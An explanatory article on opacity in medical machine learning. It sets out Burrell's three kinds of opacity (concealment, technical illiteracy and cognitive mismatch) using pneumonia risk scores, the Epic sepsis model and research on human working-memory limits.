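# Opacity as cognitive mismatch in medical machine learning

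## What is a medical machine-learning system, and when is it called opaque?

Opacity as cognitive mismatch is the difficulty of understanding some machine-learning models because their computation does not fit the scale and form of human reasoning. The difficulty remains even when a skilled person can inspect everything inside the model. The sociologist Jenna Burrell described it in 2016. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley later gave it this name and applied it to medicine, where a doctor may have to act on a model's output and take responsibility for the result.

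Machine learning is a way of making software by having a computer derive a rule from examples. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish and Hall, 2020) contrasts it with ordinary programming, in which a programmer supplies rules and data and gets answers. Machine learning starts from data and answers and produces the rules. In medicine, the data usually come from past patients' records, and the answers are those patients' diagnoses or outcomes. Estimating the risk that an adult with pneumonia will die within 30 days can illustrate most of the vocabulary.

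### Scoring the risk by hand

Doctors can do this task without any machine learning. CURB-65 is a bedside score that gives one point for each of five findings:

- confusion
- urea above 7 mmol/L (urea is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood)
- 30 or more breaths a minute
- low blood pressure, meaning a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg or a diastolic pressure of 60 or less
- age 65 or over

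*Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital* (2003) pooled data on patients from the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands and used 80% of it to develop the CURB-65 score. The score is still in standard use. NICE, which sets clinical guidance in England, calls for CURB-65 in hospital and a version without the blood test in primary care in its quality standard *Pneumonia* (2025).

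A hypothetical 71-year-old patient breathes 32 times a minute and has a urea level of 6 mmol/L, normal blood pressure and no confusion. The patient gets one point for age and one for breathing rate, so the score is 2, a common threshold for hospital admission.

A score of 2 can be turned into a risk estimate by counting deaths among patients with that score. *Early identification of severe community-acquired pneumonia* reports death rates by score for 1,311 patients. Within 30 days, 3.5% of patients who scored 0 had died, as had 11.5% of those who scored 1, 18.5% of those who scored 2 (73 of 395), 26.9% of those who scored 3 and 45.0% of those who scored 4. The rate fell to 38.9% at the top score of 5, but only 18 patients had that score. The rates also depend on which patients are counted. Among patients who lived in long-term care or received treatment such as dialysis, 23.6% of those who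 scored 2 died (25 of 106), compared with 16.6% of the other patients with that score. Chance could explain a gap of that size in groups this small, but a hospital with many patients in long-term care or on such treatment would be unwise to assume it does.

### From points to weights

CURB-65 treats its five findings as equally serious. A logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest statistical models in medicine, lets each finding count for a different amount. The five findings become its *input features*, the items of data that go into the model. Each takes the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model multiplies each feature by a number called a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

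risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights and the constant are the model's *parameters*, the numbers set during training. The table applies invented but plausible parameters to the same patient.

| Input feature | Patient | CURB-65 points | Weight | Added to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | No | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Urea above 7 mmol/L | No (6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30 or more breaths a minute | Yes (32) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
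| Low blood pressure | No | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Age 65 or over | Yes (71) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Constant | | | | −3.5 |
| Total | | 2 | | −2.4 |

With *z* at −2.4, the model's output is a risk of 8.3%.

A weight has an exact meaning, most easily stated in odds, the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. Raising e to the power of the weight gives the factor by which the finding multiplies the odds when the other four findings stay the same. For fast breathing, e^0.7 is about 2, so the odds double. Without fast breathing, this patient's risk would be 4.3% instead of 8.3%. For a patient with a 50% risk, the same doubling of the odds would raise the risk to 67%. The weight records an association in past patients, so slowing a patient's breathing would not necessarily halve the odds of death.

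With unequal weights, patients with the same CURB-65 score can have different predicted risks. A patient under 65 with confusion and raised urea also scores 2, but has a predicted risk of 13.0% under these parameters.

Real data support giving the five findings different weights. *Enhancing pneumonia prognosis in the emergency department* fitted a Cox regression, a relative of logistic regression that models the rate of death over time, to 4,891 hospital admissions. Raised urea received a weight of 0.83, confusion 0.74, fast breathing 0.72, age 0.39 and low blood pressure 0.29. A logistic regression on the five findings alone would produce slightly different weights, partly because the Cox model also included a score computed from blood counts, which accounted for some of the prediction.

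The cut-offs are another simplification. A urea of 6 scores the same as a urea of 3, while 7.1 adds a full point. Jones, Jones and colleagues (2010), in *CURB-65 Pneumonia Severity Assessment Adapted for Electronic Decision Support*, replaced the yes-or-no findings with weighted measurements on a continuous scale, using the records of 2,069 patients at an American teaching hospital. Their electronic version predicted death more accurately than the original, but nobody could work it out at the bedside by adding up points.

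### Training, the trained model and the system around it

*Training* is the process that finds the parameters. In logistic regression, the computer searches for the weights that best fit past patients' outcomes. It starts from provisional weights, calculates a risk for every patient in the training data and compares it with the outcome. A standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. For the patient in the table, an estimated risk of 8.3% would incur a penalty of 0.09 if the patient survived and 2.49 if the patient died. The computer adds up the penalties, adjusts the weights to lower the total, and repeats until no adjustment lowers it further. Developers then test the model on patients kept out of training, because a model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new patients. In the Cox regression study, the 4,891 training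 patients came from 2019 and 2020 and the 1,764 test patients from 2021.

Ordish and Hall distinguish three things that people conflate in everyday speech. The learning *algorithm* is the procedure that searches for the parameters. The *trained model* is the result, in this case a formula with six numbers. The *system* is everything around the model, including the screen, the connection to patient records and any physical device. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia Clinical Decision Support Training*, from AHRQ, a US federal agency for healthcare research, describes a system built around CURB-65. The software takes age, blood pressure, breathing rate and, where available, the urea result from the electronic record. Once the chest X-ray result is in, it displays the patient's predicted 30-day mortality and the place of care that guidelines recommend. A clinician can add a point for confusion, and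 the software records the clinician's decision. The slides also repeat a guideline's advice that doctors should supplement any score with their own judgement, for instance about whether the patient can reliably take tablets at home.

A trained model could take the place of CURB-65 inside such a system, and the screen might look much the same.

### Models that do more than add

In the logistic regression above, fast breathing adds 0.7 for every patient, regardless of their age or whether they are confused. In a non-linear model, the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, or can rise and then fall as a measurement increases. Several families of model work this way.

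A *deep network* passes its input features through many layers of simple calculations, each layer working on the results of the one before. The patterns it computes along the way are its *internal features*. Deep networks underlie much of the software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy or alerts a stroke team to a suspected blocked artery on a CT scan. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, a 2026 review, lists a network that estimates 30-day mortality from the chest X-ray alone, with the individual pixels as input features. The network was developed with data from 7,105 patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It outperformed CURB-65 in a later group of patients, although its predicted risks matched actual deaths less well in outside test groups.

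A *tree ensemble* combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which is a branching series of questions about the input features. Ordish and Hall's survey of medical applications includes one for emergency-department triage that uses vital signs, the patient's main complaint and medical history to predict who will need critical care, an emergency procedure or a hospital bed. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini et al., 2026) describes another, tested on records from a Boston hospital. This model uses the first six hours of data to identify pneumonia inpatients who are unlikely to deteriorate or die.

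A *support vector machine* draws a boundary between groups of patients. A *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two cases are, allows the boundary to curve. Ordish and Hall's survey includes a version that predicts quantities instead of groups and is used to forecast patients' blood glucose.

Another non-linear model is the causal probabilistic network, which links variables by the probability of one given another. One such network in the 2026 pneumonia review predicted 30-day mortality better than CURB-65, but no better than the Pneumonia Severity Index, an older and longer score that also requires no machine learning.

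Of these examples, the polyp and stroke software is on the market, whereas the pneumonia models come from studies of past records. Ordish and Hall warn that their own survey mixes tools in use with speculative ones.

### How widely medicine uses such systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a list of AI-enabled devices that is the best public record of what is on the market. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations up to June 2026, or 1,195 distinct devices after merging repeat listings. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,357 of the American listings by function and found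 that 57.5% interpret images or signals, while 28.0% support decisions or make predictions, as a pneumonia risk model would.

An authorization lets a company sell a device but doesn't show whether anybody uses it. Hospital surveys come closer to measuring use. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported predictive AI built into their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier, and about nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their records system in 2024.

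These figures don't measure how many of the systems are hard to understand. The hospital survey's definition of predictive AI includes traditional statistics, so a hospital that uses only logistic regression counts as a user. The FDA list gives each device's name, maker, date, submission number, review panel and product code, but not the type of model inside. About a quarter of its entries are scanners and other imaging equipment, in which AI typically sharpens the picture or automates a setting. Alshahrani suggests that clinicians may be less aware of AI in such equipment than of standalone software, though nobody has studied this directly.

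### Opacity and the "black box"

In Burrell's general definition, a system is opaque when someone who receives its output has little concrete sense of how or why that output followed from the inputs.

The definition gives different results for different models when applied to the 71-year-old. A doctor can retrace a CURB-65 score of 2 in seconds. With the table at hand, the doctor can also trace the logistic regression's 8.3% to two findings and a constant, and work out what the figure would be if the patient's breathing slowed. If a tree ensemble returned 8.3%, the doctor would have the patient's data and the number, but no evident way to get from one to the other. A patient who hears only "your score is two" is in much the same position with CURB-65. Opacity is therefore a relation between a model and a particular person, so one model can be opaque to the patient, clear to the doctor and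 clearer still to the statistician who built it.

The definition also does not specify what causes the opacity. A company may have kept the model secret, the person may lack the skill to read it, or even a skilled reader with full access may be unable to follow the computation.

The popular term "black box" blurs the distinction between these causes and adds another meaning. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, reserve the term for algorithms too complex for people to follow, not for trade secrets or a lay reader's lack of training. Other writers call any undisclosed commercial product a black box. Ordish and Hall adopt another use from the statistician Leo Breiman, who applies the term to the real-world process that connects inputs to outcomes. For pneumonia, that process is whatever happens in the body between fast breathing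 on Monday and death on Friday. Ordish and Hall also apply the term to models that offer no direct explanation of their predictions.

Breiman's black box, the natural process that generates the data, can remain unexplained even when the model is fully disclosed. The table lists every parameter of the logistic regression, but none of them explains why patients who breathe fast die more often. Zhang and Zhang worry that, in medical AI generally, even a complete mathematical account of an output might not translate into a medical explanation, because the models capture correlations rather than causes. A doctor who objects to a black box could therefore be objecting to a trade secret, a gap in their own training, the model's arithmetic or the state of medical knowledge. Publishing the code would address the secrecy but would not explain the biology of pneumonia.

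## How do Burrell's three kinds of opacity differ?

Burrell's 2016 paper, *How the machine "thinks"*, distinguishes three causes of opacity and links each to its own remedies. Publishing a model's code removes only one of these causes. Burrell wrote about everyday classifiers, such as those used for spam filtering, fraud detection and credit scoring. Writers on medical AI have since adopted her categories, though they name and define them differently.

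### Causes and remedies

Burrell's heading for the first category is "intentional corporate or state secrecy", which Hatherley calls *opacity as intentional concealment*. An organisation keeps a model's code, parameters or data secret, usually to protect a commercial advantage, though it may also want to stop people gaming the system or to hide something from regulators. The model is then opaque to everyone outside the organisation, including experts. The remedy is disclosure, which can be limited to an independent auditor who inspects the model and keeps the company's secrets.

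*Opacity as technical illiteracy* arises because reading code and models is a specialist skill. It affects most patients, many clinicians, and often the lawyers and officials who act for them. Burrell's remedy is education, starting at school. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone recommends a quicker remedy, having an expert interpret the system for the people it affects.

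Burrell's remaining kind of opacity is "opacity as the way algorithms operate at the scale of application". A useful model may combine a great many input features, and training sets its parameters without regard to whether anyone could understand the resulting model. Burrell demonstrated the problem with programs that recognise handwritten digits and filter spam. Even the developers cannot understand such a model, so neither disclosure nor education is enough. Developers can build a simpler model. Outsiders can test the model without knowing why it gave an output, for example by checking whether its errors fall more heavily on one group of people. An institution can also decide not to use machine learning for the task.

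Zhang and Zhang apply the same scheme to medicine. They expect regulation to reduce concealment and education to reduce illiteracy, but describe the remaining kind as inherent to machine learning. That is too broad, because the pneumonia regression is also machine learning, and a doctor can retrace its six-parameter calculation with a table and a calculator.

### The name "cognitive mismatch"

"Cognitive mismatch" is Hatherley's label for the kind of opacity that Burrell attributes to a "mismatch" between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Optimisation is the search for the best-fitting parameters, and high dimensionality means that the search involves very many quantities at once. Semantic interpretation is explanation through meaningful concepts, as when a doctor says that a patient is at risk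 because he is confused and breathing fast.

Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis on AI and the doctor-patient relationship, uses the label "opacity as cognitive mismatch", which he credits to Burrell. Other commentators on her paper also use the phrase. Hatherley defines this kind of opacity as occurring when a system's "causal reasoning process" cannot be explained in terms that humans can understand. He singles it out because it is characteristic of several powerful types of model that developers often use in medicine, and he argues that it often leaves doctors unable to answer patients' questions.

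Read literally, Hatherley's definition is stricter than Burrell's because it places the explanation beyond human understanding altogether. Burrell's "human-scale" allows for degrees, since a reader may struggle to follow a model with 20 decision trees and be unable to follow one with 2,000. Few medical models would meet Hatherley's definition, because each step in them is arithmetic that a person could check. Yet Hatherley applies the term to tree ensembles, support vector machines and non-linear models as well as deep networks. He presumably means that nobody can give an understandable account of all the steps taken together.

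Readers can also misunderstand the word "causal", which most naturally refers to the computer's steps from input to output, not to the causes of disease.

Burrell's wording also covers training, when optimisation takes place, so it extends to *training opacity*, experts' inability to say how the data led to the parameters. Hatherley's definition better fits *inference opacity*, experts' inability to say why a model gives this output for this input. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) attributes training opacity to the sensitivity of learning algorithms, which can respond to tiny changes in the training data and even to the order in which the data arrive. The same paper cites Burrell for her three causes but calls the last one "model size or complexity", which leaves out the mismatch with human reasoning. Anyone could follow a score that gave one point for each of 500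 findings, even though it would be large.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, stay closer to Burrell's wording and place the mismatch "at the deepest level" of the three causes.

### A test to tell them apart

Burrell's categories suggest a practical test. Someone who cannot tell why a model gave an output receives the code, the parameters and the data. If they can now explain the output, concealment was the only obstacle. If they cannot, but an expert with the same material can, the first reader lacked the skill. Anything the expert still cannot explain is opaque because of the cognitive mismatch.

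*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) examines what victims of AI errors would have to prove in court. It notes that even a system's creators, with access to the source code, trained parameters and datasets, may find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision. A patient who sues could therefore obtain every file and still struggle to prove what caused the harm.

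The test makes the line between illiteracy and the mismatch look sharper than it is. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who could understand a model in principle but cannot in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to examine. More training would not help them, so "illiteracy" is a poor word for their difficulty, and the test would count it as part of the mismatch. The paper also describes systems that no user or developer is in a position to understand even in principle. The test cannot separate these from systems that are opaque only in practice, because the expert fails to understand either kind. Its result also depends on the expert, the tools and the time allowed. A statistician might give up after an afternoon on a model that a specialist could describe after a year.

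### Concealment: the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, although it was proprietary.

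In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, a test on patients its developer had not chosen. Across nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its fact sheet, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

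Part of the gap came from a disagreement over what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined using billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the original model ranged from 47% to 83% on the same measure. A Northwell Health meta-analysis, covered by TechTarget, found an average of 65%.

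None of these studies needed the model's formula. A hospital has both the model's scores and its patients' outcomes, so it can compare them. This comparison can expose poor performance even when the formula is concealed, but it does not identify the fault inside the model.

Disclosure could have gone further. The original model was a penalised logistic regression, a version of the pneumonia formula in which training discourages large weights. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* adds that its weights were static. With the list of input features and their weights, a statistician could have retraced how any score was calculated. The list of features alone would have raised a question, because it included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that counts the order is partly repeating the doctor's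 judgement. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's weak results.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues compared the two at four US health systems, using 227,091 patient visits and stays.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Penalised logistic regression | Tree ensemble |
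| How often a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Users in August 2025 | More than 100 healthcare organisations | 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals |

Version 2 did better at every site, but its calculations are harder to retrace, and all four health systems had adjusted its parameters to their own past patients. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those scores as alert thresholds, a patient who scored 30 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Publishing the weights of version 1 would have answered most of a statistician's questions. Publishing version 2 would also end the concealment, but the statistician would still have to work out how a tree ensemble produced its scores.

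### Illiteracy: a formula in the wrong hands

Technical illiteracy can make even a public, simple model opaque. Suppose a doctor who has never studied statistics receives the pneumonia regression, in which confusion has a weight of 0.8. The doctor might assume that confusion adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk of death, raising the 71-year-old patient's risk from 8.3% to 9.1%. Confusion actually multiplies the odds of death by e^0.8, or about 2.2, which raises the risk to 16.8%. A colleague trained in statistics could correct the mistake in ten minutes.

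Hatherley compares such a reader to a motorist who looks under the bonnet without knowing how an engine works. The motorist can call a mechanic, and a hospital can employ a statistician, so not every clinician has to learn to read models.

Clinicians do need to understand what an output means for the patient in front of them. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whom version 2 flagged had sepsis, so there were nearly seven false alarms for every correct alert. A doctor who knows only that the model ranks patients correctly 82% of the time could easily mistake an alert for a near-certain diagnosis. Cofone also warns that people who oversee a decision may defer to technical authority they cannot evaluate.

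### The mismatch: a fully published image classifier

Suppose a hospital publishes everything about a deep network that classifies photographs of moles, including the code, all 25 million parameters, the training photographs with their diagnoses and a log of the training run. The hospital then asks engineers who have built similar networks why this one gave a photograph a 91% probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

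The engineers can reproduce the 91% exactly and list every multiplication behind it. A network of this size may perform four billion multiplications for one photograph, which would take about 127 years to read at one per second. Even someone who finished the list would not have the kind of reason a dermatologist gives, such as an irregular border or uneven colour, because no parameter is labelled that way. The engineers could cover part of the mole and watch the output change, but that would be an experiment on the model rather than a reading of its calculations. The hospital has concealed nothing and the engineers are experts, so their remaining difficulty is the mismatch.

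Burrell's remedies for this kind of opacity still apply. The hospital could try a simpler model or leave the diagnosis to dermatologists. It could also measure the network's error rate on different skin colours without asking why the errors occur. That check matters because Zhang and Zhang report that databases of skin lesions contain few images of darker skin.

### Systems with more than one kind

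A nurse untrained in machine learning faces all three kinds of opacity when receiving an alert from version 2 of the Epic model. The model is proprietary, the nurse could not read it even if it were public, and an expert would struggle to follow its many trees. Removing one of these obstacles would leave the other two in place.

Concealment can also be mistaken for cognitive mismatch. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) presents a constructed case based on known problems with real sepsis models. The case concerns the UK's duty of candour, which requires healthcare providers to be open with patients after serious safety incidents. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. Triage software rates her as low risk, so staff send other patients to a senior clinician first.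 Several hours later she develops septic shock. She had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, and the model relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. Investigators cannot work out why her confusion affected the rating so little. The vendor cites proprietary constraints and refuses to disclose the model's architecture or weights.

Ibrahim and Hudson describe the inability to explain as "intrinsic to the architecture of the system itself". Their case does not establish this, because nobody in it has examined the model, which could be as simple as version 1 of the Epic model.

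Suppose the software was a logistic regression with an invented constant of −4 and invented weights of 1.5 for a fast heart rate and 0.7 for confusion. The woman's total would be −3.3 and her risk 3.6%. A fast heart rate would have raised the risk to 14.2%. The investigators could then tell her that the software had given her confusion its full weight, but that the beta-blocker had masked the fast heart rate, which would have raised her score most.

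If the software was a deep network, disclosure would leave the investigators in much the same position as the engineers with the mole classifier. When a hospital buys such a system, a contract that guarantees access to the weights would solve most of the problem if the model is a regression. With a deep network, the hospital would also have to decide whether to accept a model that its own experts could not explain.

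Ibrahim and Hudson want an explanation to include the main clinical features behind an output, its logic in medical terms, and the model's known error rates in similar patients. A vendor with suitable test data can supply the error rates for any type of model, however complex.

Cofone makes a similar argument about nH Predict, software that a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court ordered it in March 2026 to produce internal documents. Much of the evidence against the system did not require access to the model. A US Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the software went live. According to the lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 patients appealed a denial, but those who did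 won about nine times in ten. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so these results do not give the overall error rate. Cofone concludes that the system was never too complex to evaluate, and he considers deliberate secrecy the most consequential kind of opacity. The mismatch can still be the deepest kind, because it would remain even if a company chose to disclose everything.

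## What puts a model's reasoning beyond human-scale interpretation?

Burrell's account of the mismatch brings together two difficulties. One is *scale*, because a model can combine more quantities, and more interactions between them, than anyone can hold in mind. The other is *meaning*, because the quantities inside a model, or how the model uses them, may not match any of the concepts and reasons that people work with. The mole classifier has both difficulties, but either can occur without the other. They also call for different remedies; for example, shrinking a model helps with scale but may not help with meaning.

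### Too complex or too strange

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, an article for lawyers, Selbst and Barocas (2018) build on Burrell's categories. They call a model *inscrutable* when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". A model is *non-intuitive* when a reader can see which statistical relationship drives the output but cannot sensibly explain why it holds. As an example, they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat for breakfast.

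A set of rules can be too large for a person to understand even when every rule is familiar. Suppose a hospital wrote its pneumonia policy as a table, with one row for each combination of findings. The five yes-or-no findings of CURB-65 give 32 combinations, which fit on a page. Twenty findings would give 1,048,576. A doctor could agree with every row they checked and still not understand the table as a whole.

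Duede makes a similar point in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), using terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is "intelligible" if a reader can work out what its parts stand for, and "fathomable" if the reader can immediately grasp how it gets from features to outputs. Duede's example of an intelligible but unfathomable model is the random forest, a kind of tree ensemble. The paper wrongly calls random forests linear, but the example doesn't depend on this error.

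A model that anyone could read can also be strange. Selbst and Barocas describe a real credit-scoring system that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 if they had lived there up to about three and a half years. Applicants had to stay seven and a half years to get back to 39. Selbst and Barocas treat the system as an example of complexity, but a reader could learn these bands in a minute. It is much harder to explain why someone who moved in last month should be a better risk than someone who moved in two years ago.

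*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Selbst and Barocas would call this counterintuitive, meaning the opposite of what people expect. They reserve "non-intuitive" for relationships about which intuition offers no guidance. The asthma pattern makes sense to someone who knows how hospitals treated the patients, but the model does not contain that information.

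Restricting models to causal relationships would not guarantee that people find their reasoning familiar. Selbst and Barocas point out that causal relationships can be as unexpected as correlations, even when careful experiments establish them. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and were surprised to learn that a bacterium causes many of them.

In a footnote that cites Burrell, Selbst and Barocas count features with no ready meaning as a form of inscrutability, a slightly different division from the one between scale and meaning. They then set such features aside because models in areas like credit mostly use features that experts chose by hand, such as length of employment. But in medical imaging, a deep network computes its own internal features from the pixels. For medicine, it is more useful to treat nameless features as a problem of meaning, since a network with only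 a few of them could still puzzle its reader.

The article also names four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can follow a model. In a linear model, the output changes at a constant rate as an input changes. In a monotonic model, the output moves in only one direction as an input increases. In a continuous model, the output has no sudden jumps. Dimensionality is the number of variables, and people cannot picture more than three at once.

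Medical training makes some of these properties matter less. The CURB-65 score jumps by a full point when urea passes 7 mmol/L, and doctors follow this discontinuity easily. Nurses know that very low and very high body temperatures are both alarming, so they are used to a risk that is not monotonic. Clinicians find high dimensionality harder to get used to.

### How much a person can hold in mind

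In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested, as a rough estimate, that people can keep about seven items in short-term memory. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of later evidence and argued for a limit of three to five *chunks*, which are meaningful groups that memory handles as single items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to somebody who recognises the groups.

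*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan compared memory for single words with memory for word pairs that participants had already learned. When participants could not silently rehearse the list, they recalled about three chunks, regardless of the list's length or whether each chunk held one word or two. Learning the pairs let them remember more words but not more chunks.

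Clinical experience probably helps in the same way. A student may see confusion, a racing pulse and low blood pressure as three items, while an intensive-care doctor who has seen septic shock many times may see them as one. Experience doesn't help at first with a network's internal features, because nobody has learned to group them.

Memory span also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports spans of around eight for digits, nearly six for concrete words and between four and five for colours, but only one or two for shaded cubes. If unnamed visual patterns are generally that hard to retain, a reader could hold fewer of a network's internal features in mind than of a patient's symptoms, and the features' lack of meaning would add to the difficulty caused by their number. This is a guess, since these studies did not use features from a network.

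Psychologists still disagree about how many units working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to compare a theory that puts the limit at four with one that puts it at seven. Either limit is far too low for a person to hold a model's millions of parameters in mind at once.

Working out how several things affect one another is harder than remembering them. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), using statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For instance, if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate, freshness interacts with flavour. If that difference depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way. The reader has to consider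 all the variables together, because none can be dropped or dealt with separately.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading this kind of data. They looked at bar graphs of invented results and chose words to complete a description of each pattern. Every variable had two values. To make sure that the harder problems were not simply longer, the researchers compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same number of bars and about the same amount of text.

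Accuracy and speed were significantly lower for four-way interactions than for three-way ones, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes remarks such as "I kept losing information". The sample was small, at thirty people, but they were experts at the task and the graphs contained nothing unfamiliar.

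Interactions of this kind are common in medicine. A normal heart rate is less reassuring in a patient who takes a beta-blocker, which is a two-way interaction. If the size of that effect also depends on age, temperature and kidney function, the interaction is five-way. A model with 20 input features has 190 possible pairs, 1,140 three-way combinations and 4,845 four-way combinations, and a non-linear model can use any of them.

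Halford's result limits only how many variables a person can consider at once. A reader can take the weights of a logistic regression one at a time, however many there are. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that inference opacity arises when a model has more parameters than short-term memory can hold. The pneumonia regression has six parameters, more than Cowan's limit, yet it is easy to retrace.

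People also get around the limit by merging several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates the drawback with speed, which is distance divided by time but which a driver reads as a single position on a dial. The dial is enough for someone who only wants to know the current speed, but it does not show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer. Similarly, a CURB-65 score of 2 is easy to pass on to a colleague, but it does not show whether the patient is old and breathing fast or young and confused with raised urea.

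Overloaded people may simplify a task without noticing. Halford's team warned in a University of Queensland statement (2005) that a worker may leave out part of the task and so make the wrong decision. The team thought this most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual ways, both of which are common in emergency departments.

### Working through a model by hand

Lipton turned the idea of a human-scale model into a criterion, *simulatability*. A model meets it if a person can use the input data and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but suggests that human capacity is so limited that people could disagree only within a few orders of magnitude. At one step per second, the pneumonia regression takes well under a minute, a model with a thousand steps takes 17 minutes, and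 one with a million steps takes nearly 12 days without stopping. Readers may disagree about whether the thousand-step model is simulatable, but hardly about the mole classifier, whose multiplications would take more than a century.

The size of a whole model and the work needed for one prediction can differ greatly. A full decision tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but the prediction for any one patient uses only ten. A doctor could easily follow those ten without knowing how the tree handles other patients. Selbst and Barocas likewise allow for partial simulation, in which a person can predict how some inputs, but not all, affect the output.

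No type of model automatically meets Lipton's criterion. A linear model with a very large number of inputs, a large set of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the criterion by capping the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Lipton has a separate criterion for meaning, *decomposability*, which requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A branch of a decision tree meets it if the branch represents, for example, all patients with a diastolic blood pressure above 150. A tree of ten questions about a network's unlabelled internal features would be simulatable but not decomposable.

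In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well people can simulate a model. Across four experiments, 3,800 members of the public predicted New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of about 250. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth had no model.

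Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price for every apartment in the test, so the groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it. After practising on ten apartments, these participants guessed what the model would predict for twelve more. They then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

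People who saw two features with visible weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw eight visible weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. Still, the eight-feature model was very simple. It was linear, had no interactions, and used familiar features such as bathrooms.

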